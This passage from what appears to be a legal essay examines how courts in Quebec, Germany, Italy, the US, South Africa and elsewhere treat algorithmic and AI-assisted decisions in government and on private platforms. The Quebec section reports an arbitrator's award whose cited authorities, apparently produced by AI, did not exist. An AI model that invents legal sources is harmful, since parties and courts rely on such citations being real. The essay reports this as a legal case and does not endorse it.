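The remaining objection is that software cannot receive a power at all, any more than a calculator can when an official uses it to add up a claimant's income. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, takes this view of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He regards them as tools that officials can use well or badly, and thinks the mistake is treating them as decision-makers or sources of authority.

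This is right about the word "delegation", but it does not make the official's decision lawful. Courts have long set aside decisions by officials who simply did what somebody else told them, even when that person had no official role. Those decisions were unlawful because the authorised person never exercised the discretion, whether or not anyone else legally received it. The argument is therefore better put without the word "delegate". Somebody with authority must exercise the judgment that the statute calls for, and an official who adopts an algorithm's output without examining it has not done so.

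Whether the official or the software made the decision is therefore a question of evidence. In two Canadian cases, unsuccessful immigration applicants complained that officers had used software called Chinook. The Federal Court rejected both complaints because the evidence showed that the officers had decided. Chinook was an easy case, since the immigration department describes it as an Excel-based program that displays information from the file and has no algorithm for making decisions. If the program had recommended refusals, the court would have had to look much harder at how the officers used its recommendations.

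### The Quebec arbitration ruling

The discussion of Chinook comes from a Quebec judgment that did find a delegation to AI. It concerned an arbitrator, who decides a private dispute under an agreement between the parties. A care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for places it had kept available. The agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the notice came almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late. *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (Sheehan, 2026) annulled his award on 22 April 2026.

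Quebec courts cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan rejected the argument that the time limit made the award contrary to public order, noting that the Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice clause. Jeanniot's result may well have been correct, but the only authorities he cited in support of his own reasoning were one article, which could not be found, and three court decisions and one arbitral award, none of which existed.

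There was no direct proof that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan inferred it on the balance of probabilities, without expert evidence, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

The invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence about who decided the case, because Jeanniot could have concluded by himself that the claim was late and then asked a chatbot to write up the decision. Sheehan answers that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quotes the Court of Appeal's remark that anyone who judges cases knows how often trying to justify a first impression reveals that it was wrong. An arbitrator who doesn't write the reasons misses that test. The argument applies less well to a routine benefit refusal, which a caseworker may justify in a sentence at most.

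The judgment does not ban AI from decision-making. Arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks and translation help if they remain responsible for the writing. Sheehan adds that minimal use of AI, or use on a minor point, might lead to a different result.

### How much depends on the parties' choice

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Sookman (2026) presents it as based on the principle that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's decision. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) extends its guidelines to judicial decisions, and the Mondaq article also applies them to administrative decision-makers. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* stays closer to the facts and stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the ground for annulment.

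The legal ground does depend on arbitration. Sheehan annulled the award because Jeanniot had not followed the arbitral procedure, which a Quebec court enforces out of respect for the parties' agreement. A benefits claimant has made no such agreement with the agency. Sheehan adds that courts apply other standards on appeal or in judicial review, where a reasonable decision might survive a similar breach, but he leaves that question open.

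His reasons for forbidding delegation apply beyond arbitration. They are the parties' freedom to choose their arbitrator, the value of written reasons, the secrecy of deliberations and public confidence in the process. Only the first is specific to arbitration, and even that freedom was limited here, since the parties had to pick from a list of ten names attached to an agreement between the health ministry and an association of care providers. Sheehan also cites the Supreme Court of Canada's statement that a body with a statutory power must exercise it itself unless the law allows otherwise, and the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance that no judge may delegate a decision to a computer program. In public law, the legislature's choice of which office decides can take the place of the parties' choice of arbitrator. The Mondaq article is probably right about the principle, but it treats as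 settled a question that Sheehan expressly left open.

The judgment also addresses discretion. Sheehan lists the rigidity of programmed logic among the risks of using AI, because discretionary decisions have to reflect community values and individual circumstances. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake 2026) picks out the same point. Rigidity is a real feature of systems that apply "if this, then that" rules, but the description fits a language model poorly, since it produces whatever text is statistically likely and can give two different answers to the same question. That inconsistency is also a reason for distrust.

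### Germany: no discretion for machines

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to fine someone who has broken a rule. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

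An agency can apply this test before it buys any software, which is a great advantage over an inquiry into what an official was thinking. But section 35a covers only fully automated acts. If a caseworker approves each refusal with a click, the agency can argue that the section does not apply, which again raises the question of whether the caseworker exercised independent judgment. The test also gives a legislature that wants automation a reason to remove discretion from the statute. For example, a rule that cuts off benefits for everyone who misses two appointments is easy to automate, but it treats a claimant who was in hospital the same as one who forgot.

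Benefits and taxes have their own provisions. Under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a social security decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and that the automatic process would miss. Because section 31a does not mention discretion, it lets authorities automate a wider range of decisions than section 35a does, but it gives the claimant in hospital a way to reach an official.

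### Italy: conditions on the algorithm

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, answered this question without a statute like section 35a. Its two main judgments, 2270/2019 and 8472/2019, arose from a national programme in which the education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were assigned to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted, and the ministry could not explain why.

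In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in technical form, which officials must be able to explain and judges must be able to review in full. It also held that the administration must exercise any discretion when it designs the software and cannot leave it to the program.

Judgment 8472, from December of the same year, set out three principles:

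- **Knowability.** People must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand the logic behind it. A supplier cannot rely on trade secrets, because it accepted the need for transparency when it put its software at the service of public power.
- **Non-exclusivity.** The process must include a human contribution that can check, confirm or overturn the automated result.
- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must use suitable statistical procedures and correct errors in the data so that the algorithm does not discriminate.

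The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, so Italian law differs from section 35a on this point. It found that the failure to explain how the software had allocated the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

An agency that meets the three principles addresses much of the concern behind the rule against sub-delegation, because a named official can see how the result came about and can change it. Knowability is the hardest principle for learning systems to meet, and France's constitutional court has gone further by barring administrative decisions based solely on algorithms that revise their own rules. Non-exclusivity is easier to satisfy formally, since a human who has the power to overturn results but never uses it would be enough. A claimant would then have to show that the human's contribution was not real.

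### The humanities grants

A dispute over cancelled grants in the United States shows that a decision can lack legal authority whether or not an algorithm was involved. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship. Congress gave the decisions on grants to its chair, who must normally receive a recommendation from a council of private citizens first. Congress also limited delegation, so the council may let the chair act alone only on applications for $30,000 or less and must review what the chair does.

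In March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). NEH staff had already rated existing grants for their connection with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Fox took grants that the staff had marked as unconnected and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each one related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI, and neither man read the applications. The grants that ChatGPT classed as DEI included a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings.

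DOGE then listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs "wholesale" as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations. The court describes a smaller role for ChatGPT. The final lists combined its answers with the staff ratings. DOGE also used keyword searches, and it targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.

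On 7 May 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations of humanities grants violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to terminate them (McMahon, 2026). She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026).

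The ruling on authority depended on which people had made the decision. The government maintained that the acting chair, Michael McDonald, had made the final decision, and the letters to grantees carried his name. But DOGE staff had written the letters, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald had emailed them asking to spare some of the grants, while adding that "it's your decision", and they refused. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. DOGE was outside the agency, and American courts generally let the head of an agency delegate work to subordinates but not to outsiders without permission from Congress, as a federal appeals court held in *U.S. Telecom Association v FCC* (2004).

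According to Ascher, the government also argued that the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided "context" and had not tainted the decisions. The court replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results, so "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes." This fits the view that software is a tool. But whether the classifications were the government's own is a separate question from whether the grants were validly cancelled, because nobody with the power to cancel them had decided to do so.

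If McDonald had typed the same prompt himself and signed the list unread, DOGE's lack of authority would have been irrelevant. The grantees could still have relied on their constitutional rights and on McMahon's view that the statute does not let an administration revoke awarded grants wholesale because it disagrees with them. But they would have needed the argument about independent judgment to show that McDonald had not really decided.

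They would also have needed evidence. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and the court then thought the challenge to DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed. After the court ordered a fuller record, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the prompts, the keywords and DOGE's part in the decisions. A claimant with only a signed refusal letter, and no organization to pay for the litigation, would probably never obtain such records.

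### South Africa's relief grant

The South African government had express rules authorising automation, but it still lost in the High Court. In May 2020 it introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month (about $23), for people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and provided for automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. In many cases officials treated the results as final.

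The checks could count any deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money the applicant had received for somebody else. Some databases were out of date and probably listed people without jobs as employed. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, but the regulations also set an income threshold, so the checks may not explain all of it.

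The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. As Gaffley reads it, the judgment does not make automated decisions unlawful in themselves, but a regulation can authorise a system only if the regulation is valid. These rules shut out people whom the constitution entitles to social assistance. A deeming clause in an ordinary statute would face the same test in any country where courts can strike down legislation.

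There was also a dispute over who had been in charge. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, the court rebuked the National Treasury for overreaching into social policy and imposing unlawful requirements on applicants to save money. This is the winning side's summary, but the situation it describes resembles the NEH case, in which outsiders took over choices that the law had given to someone else.

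The government appealed. allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* reports the Treasury's argument that the judge treated the grant as a general anti-poverty measure and wrongly assumed a budget for about 18 million people. The Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). It reserved judgment, and the government has put its plans for a permanent basic income on hold until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Gaffley fears that a government victory would put digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards. But the appeal is also about money, and the court could agree with the Treasury on that and still find that a bank deposit is poor evidence of an income.

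## When a system's design counts as a rule

South Africa's automated bank check could count any deposit as income. An official who made that mistake in one file would have wronged one applicant, but as part of the check it could affect everyone who applied. Lawyers distinguish deciding a case from making a rule because each calls for its own protections, and a system's design can fall outside both.

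The US Supreme Court distinguished general rules from individual decisions in two cases about property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged individual owners for paving a street, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and the Court held that owners had no right to be heard before the increase. Justice Holmes reasoned that a general rule affects too many people for each to have a say, so they must rely on their power over those who make it.

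Congress gave the public a more direct say in federal agencies' rules through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before adopting a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its choice, a process known as notice and comment. Many states, including Arkansas, have similar statutes. If an agency puts a general rule into software without this process, a claimant may still get a hearing about her own income, but nobody outside the agency has had a chance to object to how the software counts it.

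### How programming makes a rule

Suppose the benefits agency's statute lowers the payment of anyone who "lives with a partner". A caseworker can weigh those words against the facts in a file, but a program needs values it can compare. The programmer creates a "partner in household" field that accepts only yes or no. Some partners stay for part of the week, so the programmer sets a threshold of four nights. Some claimants leave the question blank, so the programmer makes the default answer yes if another adult is registered at the address.

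The statute doesn't mention four nights or registered addresses, but both bind every caseworker once the agency requires its staff to use the program. A caseworker who thinks four nights is too few can't record that opinion in the program.

Programmers make such choices even when they try to follow the law faithfully. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, a study of how Chinese law should control algorithms in public administration, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers turned traffic rules into code. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third followed a carefully written specification. The programs differed considerably, even between programmers who worked from the same text. A good specification can narrow these differences, but writing one that covers every case is very hard.

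China's traffic regulations forbid vehicles to pass on red. A technical standard for red-light cameras defines this as crossing the stop line on red and continuing to drive, and requires at least three photographs of the sequence. A driver who crosses the line and stops at once apparently does not meet this definition. Police officers review the photographs, but mainly to check that they clearly show the vehicle, time, place and facts. According to Wang Bin, the officers accept the system's definition of the offence in full. That definition therefore determines in substance what counts as a violation, although the law authorises the system only to collect evidence.

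The agency there at least wrote its definition down in a standard. Colorado's benefits system, which began operating in 2004, made thousands of wrong decisions about eligibility, many of them because programmers had distorted federal and state policy while coding it. Wang Bin, drawing on work by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, says the programmers changed more than a hundred established rules, so that the system in effect imposed new ones.

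### The Arkansas care formula

Arkansas pays for disabled people's home care through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person received. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two programmes into one and began allotting hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), according to its *Court Ordered Information*. The change affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

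Seven of them sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they alleged that the formula had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. In the announcement *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas accused the department of hiding the algorithm from public input in "an act of bureaucratic lawmaking".

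The department had adopted a regulation authorising the formula, so the courts did not have to decide whether an algorithm can be a rule. The dispute was about how much the department had to reveal in its public notice. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven, because they had shown that the cuts would do them irreparable harm and that they were likely to win. On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled in their favour because the notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the change in method. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule.

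A federal judge had already found that the department gave inadequate notice of changes in how it determined hours under the same system, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). But a letter explaining a cut to the person affected doesn't replace public notice, because it arrives after the agency has chosen the formula. Comments from nurses and recipients before then might have changed the formula.

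Griffen's ruling did not permanently block the formula. The department issued an emergency rule with the same method, and Griffen blocked it and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed with him because the department had validly used the state's procedure for emergency rules, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). After the department adopted another rule and the trial court lifted the injunction, the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot (Womack, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, 2019). A claimant who wins because notice was defective gets a new procedure, which may still lead to the same cut.

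### The disability examiner's screen

The Arkansas formula openly replaced one method with another. Software can also change how officials apply a rule whose text stays the same. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) at the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays disability benefits.

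State examiners make most of the first decisions on disability claims. They work through five questions in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
2. Is the impairment severe?
3. Does it match or equal an entry on an official list?
4. Can the claimant still do their past work?
5. Can they do any other work?

eCAT takes the examiner through these steps on a series of screens. What the examiner enters determines what comes next, so a claimant recorded as working leads to a different set of questions from one recorded as not working. At the end eCAT produces a document called the Disability Determination Explanation. When the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) examined the rollout, most staff at the sites it visited had to use the tool. Talbert describes it as mandatory for first decisions.

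The fifth question relies on the medical-vocational guidelines, which SSA published as part of its regulations in 1979. They are an algorithm on paper, made up of three tables that combine a claimant's remaining physical capacity, age, education and work experience. If the facts match a row, that row determines whether the person can adjust to other work. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) and held that the agency does not have to prove again in every case what jobs exist.

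Rule 204.00 stands outside the tables. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), it mainly covers people whose limitations do not concern strength, such as those with mental illness or poor vision, and it provides guidance instead of a fixed answer. Without amending the regulation, SSA configured version 9.0 of eCAT so that examiners could no longer use Rule 204.00 to "direct" a determination, meaning to treat the rule as settling the result. In Talbert's view, SSA adjusted how the legal standard worked across all cases by changing the tool.

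The example is weaker than it looks. The Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024), part of the agency's staff manual, says that the rule "cannot direct a determination" and must always serve as a framework. The manual cites rulings from the 1980s, so this position probably predates the tool. Examiners can still grant or deny benefits. In the manual's examples, a former dishwasher who cannot follow simple instructions qualifies, while a former shop clerk whose anxiety prevents only work with the public does not. An examiner who uses a rule as a framework must support the finding, for instance by naming occupations that the claimant could do. The block therefore seems to have prevented a legal error and required a fuller explanation.

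### Why the missing option is invisible in court

Talbert's account of the record is more persuasive than his example. The caseworker discussed earlier thinks that a partner who stays four nights a week does not live with the claimant. The program accepts only "yes", and the refusal letter states that a partner lives in the household. On appeal, the judge reads the letter and finds evidence of the four nights. The finding looks like the caseworker's own reasonable judgment. Nothing in the file shows that the caseworker would have answered differently, so the judge has no reason to ask about the threshold, and the claimant does not know there is one to challenge.

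The Inspector General's review found that in some offices that had received no training from the eCAT team, most examiners decided the claim before filling in eCAT. The tool therefore did not guide their decisions, and the resulting explanation did not always give their full reasoning.

SSA's appeal system offers some protection. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the claim afresh. Federal courts review the agency's final decision, which by then usually rests on the judge's reasoning rather than the examiner's, so Talbert probably overstates how far the examiner's screens limit what a court sees. But many claimants never appeal, so they receive only the first explanation.

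Talbert's second example avoids these difficulties. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains migrants, uses a tool that recommends whether to hold someone. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations without any public procedure, although the law still allowed release. The change had a large effect on people's liberty, and he cites an estimate that releases fell by half.

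### Translated rules and learned ones

In all these examples, people wrote the conditions. Wang Bin calls such rule-based systems "translation algorithms" (转译型算法), because designers translate legal language into code. He calls learning systems "self-learning algorithms" (自我学习型算法).

A translation algorithm, which carries out a legal text in code, leaves no discretion once it is running, so Wang Bin would control it while people are writing it. He compares this work to rule-making and gives the code the same legal character as the text it carries out. Under his approach, the agency first needs statutory authority to automate that area of its work. It may hire private programmers, but it must take part throughout and settle the important questions itself. It should use technical standards, and a specification reviewed by both lawyers and engineers, to clarify vague legal terms. It should publish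 the legal basis and the source code, and explain in general terms how the system works.

These controls fail for a self-learning algorithm, because nobody can compare its criteria with the statute line by line. Wang Bin would instead base the algorithm's legitimacy on public participation and scientific reliability. He draws on the example of medicine, where patients accept drugs they do not understand because they trust doctors' training, conflict-of-interest rules and the quality of the data. The public would have a say in which risks the law should control and which values should come first. The agency would test the technology and the data, and have officials decide a random sample of similar cases as a benchmark for the system's results.

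If officials approve 70 of 100 claims and the system approves 55 of 100 comparable ones, the agency knows from this benchmark that the system is stricter, but not yet which of them is right.

De Gregorio (2023), in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that learning systems create their own norms, so that code is "also a source of law". His example is content moderation, where what a system classifies as hate speech can change as it learns. This describes the effect well but understates the role of people. An agency that uses a trained model adopts the model's criteria, even if it cannot state them, and can be held accountable for that choice.

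Most real systems will not fit neatly into one of Wang Bin's types. The benefits agency's fraud score comes from a learned pattern, but a person chose to flag the top 2 per cent. The agency can test the pattern against a benchmark and publish the cut-off as it would any other rule.

### Where to draw the line

The argument for requiring rule-making procedure is that a system's design can bind officials. American courts look at whether an agency's action constrains officials' discretion in practice, whatever the agency calls it. A mandatory field in a system can constrain officials more completely than a written instruction, because they can disobey an instruction.

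The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretative rules, statements of policy and rules of internal procedure from notice and comment, so agencies can issue much of their internal guidance without it. The benefits agency could send its staff a memo saying that four nights a week normally amounts to living together, and a caseworker could depart from it in an unusual case. But if the software allows no exceptions, the agency can no longer defend the threshold as mere guidance.

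It also cannot easily claim to be interpreting the statute. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required structurally sound enclosures for dangerous animals, and an internal memo required fences eight feet high. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive the eight-foot figure by interpreting the regulation, and that the memo was invalid without notice and comment. The four-night threshold has the same weakness. Many software thresholds probably do too, since a programmer has to pick a number where the law gives none.

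The practical objection is that notice and comment can take a year or more, while software needs constant repair. eCAT's early users reported technical faults, and SSA offered temporary workarounds until it could fix the faults in later releases. If each fix had needed public comment, examiners would have worked with known faults for longer. The Inspector General found that the tool made it hard to miss a step and produced more consistent explanations, benefits that slower updates would put at risk.

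Talbert would therefore require closer scrutiny only when three conditions are met: officials are required to use the system in decisions about protected interests, its design limits the reasoning that the law permits across cases, and that design shapes the official record. He would exempt minor changes to the interface, thresholds or workflow that leave both the available reasoning and the pattern of outcomes largely unchanged. The third condition seems too strict, because a formula that cuts care hours is still a rule even if the agency keeps a perfect record of how it works.

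A simpler test would require rule-making procedure when a design choice settles a question the law left open, materially affects what people receive or must do, and leaves officials no real power to depart from it. The Arkansas formula meets this test if nurses could not change its result. The block on Rule 204.00 does not, because it enforced a position SSA had already taken. A repair that brings the code back into line with a published rule does not meet the test either, and ordinary update controls can cover it. In an emergency, an agency could act first and take comments afterwards.

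Whether a change to the fraud score's cut-off counts as a rule depends on what happens to flagged claims. If the agency moves the cut-off from 2 to 4 per cent, caseworkers will review 4,000 claims a year instead of 2,000. As long as claimants are paid in the meantime and caseworkers look at each file properly, the change mainly concerns how the agency uses its staff. But if the software stops payment as soon as it flags a claim, the new cut-off suspends the income of another 2,000 people, and the agency should have to propose it publicly first.

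## Whether private algorithmic power is treated like public power

A delivery company that lowers the cut-off for its fraud score generally has no duty to propose the change publicly. Suppose a courier has worked through one app for two years and earns most of her income there. The software compares her phone's location with the times she marks orders as delivered, and her fraud score passes the cut-off. The app closes her account and sends a standard message about "irregular activity". She suspects that tall buildings distorted the location signal, but the message lists no contact.

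If a public agency stops a person's benefit, she can ask what law allowed it, demand reasons and insist on a hearing. To challenge a company's decision, she has to start with the contract she accepted when she installed its app. Lawyers disagree about whether the company should owe her the duties an agency would.

### The argument for public-law duties

The argument has four premises:

1. Large platforms and employers set rules for many people and enforce them by algorithm.
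2. Those people cannot realistically leave.
3. Anyone who holds power of that kind should need authorisation and accept review.
4. Contract and competition law provide neither.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) strongly supports the claim about rules. People can choose whether to comply with a law, but the operator of a digital platform can remove that choice. Meta, for example, forbade users of its virtual world to grope one another's avatars, and also gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. According to Lazar, platforms combine a broker's flexibility with a law's reach. Brokers and matchmakers have always had some power over the people they connect, but only over a few at a time, while laws and languages shape millions of relationships but can't be rewritten overnight.

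A supermarket also sets terms for millions of customers and can ban a shoplifter, yet nobody treats it as a government. The courier's platform differs mainly in that it monitors her more closely and enforces its rules more automatically. These are differences of degree, and the argument includes no threshold for how much control a company must have before its power should be treated like public power.

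The claim that people cannot leave a platform is true only of some. Many couriers run several apps at once. But 陈 argues that a platform's advantages leave users so little choice that their agreement to its terms is not genuine consent. Mei and Broyde similarly argue that because Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, its compliance with EU data law shows that it fears exclusion, not that it accepts the EU's authority. A courier with rent to pay is in a weaker position than Meta. But someone who earns a tenth of her income from an app can probably give it up, so a court would need evidence about the particular market and worker.

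The claim about authorisation is the easiest to dispute. Governments need authority partly because they can tax and imprison people who never agreed to deal with them. Companies can't, and they have freedoms of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds. If platforms could do only what a statute authorised, they would need legislation to launch a new feature. Review is easier to justify. The courier can accept the company's right to run a delivery service and still object that nobody checked the location data.

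Contract law also limits private power more than the argument implies. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer disappeared from an oil tanker, and his employer refused his widow a death benefit because it concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow, holding that an employer making such a decision under a contract must reach it rationally and consider the relevant factors, much as a public body must. But English courts have been reluctant to apply this requirement to an unqualified right to end a contract, which a platform can include in its terms.

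Competition law is less useful to the courier. In a case that 陈 cites, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services in its search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Such cases protect competition, which one courier's exclusion hardly affects. 陈 also finds that China's competition, consumer and price laws could not deal effectively with algorithmic price discrimination.

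### Competing classifications

陈 regards platforms' algorithmic power as a new, "quasi-public" social power in private hands. A platform draws this power from its technology, data and capital. These reinforce one another, as profits pay for better algorithms, which attract more users and produce more data. 陈 would give individuals new rights against platforms, impose duties on "gatekeepers" and enforce antitrust law more strictly. These remedies suit consumers and merchants better than workers, since they typically target conduct such as forcing restaurants to leave a rival app rather than closing one courier's account.

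田 treats an employer's algorithmic power as an extension of its right to manage labour. Lawyers have traced that right to the employer's need to keep order, its ownership of the equipment, or the employment contract. 田 stresses the contract because it both supports and limits the employer's power. On this view, an employer may not cut pay, discipline or dismiss someone on an algorithm's conclusion alone. It must give notice and reasons, let the worker respond, and decide without bias, and a measure that breaks these rules is void. These duties resemble those of a public agency, but 田 derives them without classifying the employer as public.

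These protections apply only to people in an employment relationship. 田 therefore wants courts to ask whether technical control has taken away the worker's autonomy. Courts would consider whether she can refuse the software's instructions, who sets her conditions, and whether the software tracks and grades her.

Courts already disagree about the status of such workers. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers" with some employment rights, but in 2023 it denied collective bargaining rights to Deliveroo riders, who could send substitutes. 田 describes two similar disputes with one Beijing courier company. Only the worker in the case with the graver harm established an employment relationship, and 田 objects that the severity of an injury should not decide a person's status.

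周 and 黄 place digital power in a "third domain", a term they take from the historian Philip Huang. Huang used it for Qing-dynasty China, where people settled many disputes in a space between village mediation and the formal courts. 周 and 黄 argue that the digital version is neither public nor private and has its own rules, contained in settings and protocols. In food delivery, they say, arrival times calculated to the minute, automatic routes and shifting delivery zones together control the courier's work and the customer's expectations.

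They propose "intermediate rights" and "intermediate duties" for their third domain, but don't specify what a claimant could demand. They would judge digital power by standards that include legality, proportionality and due process, which lawyers know mainly from public law. The third domain may therefore lead indirectly back to public-law duties.

Lazar asks what would make algorithmic power legitimate, whichever branch of law covers it. He argues that any power over others is in tension with individual liberty, social equality and a society's ability to govern itself. It can be justified if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by someone with the authority to use it. A regulator could force the delivery company to score couriers accurately and hear their appeals, and the company might still lack the authority to decide what counts as fraud. This is a demanding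 standard for a business, although platforms arguably gain some democratic authority when a legislature sets their rules. The couriers' own influence on those rules may be slight.

Mei and Broyde set a stricter condition. They draw on Protestant political thinkers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to argue that the people must lawfully delegate all public power through bodies that represent them. Tribal governments and tenant councils, for instance, could approve or reject an algorithmic system within their own domains. People could also challenge a system that posed a credible threat, before it caused harm.

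They apply these principles mainly to systems the state uses, but they also count controlling access to housing and employment among the "acts of rule". If private control of such access is public power, thousands of landlords and employers would need a public mandate for their software. Otherwise, the theory is of little use to the courier.

### The state-action limit in the United States

The US Constitution generally restrains governments. It binds a private company only if the company's conduct counts as "state action". In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a town and ran everything that a municipality would normally run. The authorities prosecuted a Jehovah's Witness for handing out literature on the town's sidewalk, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied there.

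The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania cut off a customer over unpaid bills, and she argued that it should first have given her notice and a hearing. The company had at least a partial monopoly, the state regulated it heavily, and few households can do without electricity. The customer still lost, partly because supplying electricity is not traditionally a task for the state alone. Delivering meals fits that description even less. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court likewise held that YouTube remained private regardless of how much public debate it hosted.

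In American constitutional law, then, neither a company's size nor people's dependence on it is enough to create public duties. Those duties can arise if the government compels the company's decision or takes part in it. Otherwise, workers depend on legislation for protection. Since January 2025, a Seattle ordinance has generally required app companies to give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, disclose the records behind the decision and have a human review it. The notice rule has an exception for egregious misconduct, which a company would probably invoke in a fraud case.

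### Germany's indirect horizontal effect

German courts let fundamental rights influence disputes between private parties. Lawyers call this "horizontal effect" because neither side stands above the other as the state does. The effect is usually indirect. Since the *Lüth* judgment of 1958, civil courts have had to interpret private law in light of fundamental rights, but those rights do not bind a company as they would a public authority.

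In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban that a football club had imposed on a supporter, excluding him from stadiums throughout the country. But the court held that a private organiser that opens large events to the public may not use its power over admission to exclude people without an objective reason. The organiser must make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, which normally includes hearing the person, and must give reasons on request. The court added that comparable power might come from a monopoly or structural superiority.

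In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had deleted two users' posts and restricted their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that the criminal law allows. But it struck down the relevant terms because they did not commit Facebook to telling users before it suspended their accounts, or at least after it deleted their posts. The terms also did not commit Facebook to giving reasons, letting users reply and then making a new decision. The court relied on the ordinary law on unfair standard terms, so contract law can give users a right to be heard if judges interpret it in light of fundamental rights.

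German labour law even contains a form of authorisation. An employer with a works council, a body elected by the employees, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This is probably the nearest existing equivalent to the representative consent that Mei and Broyde want, but self-employed couriers can't vote for a works council.

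### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

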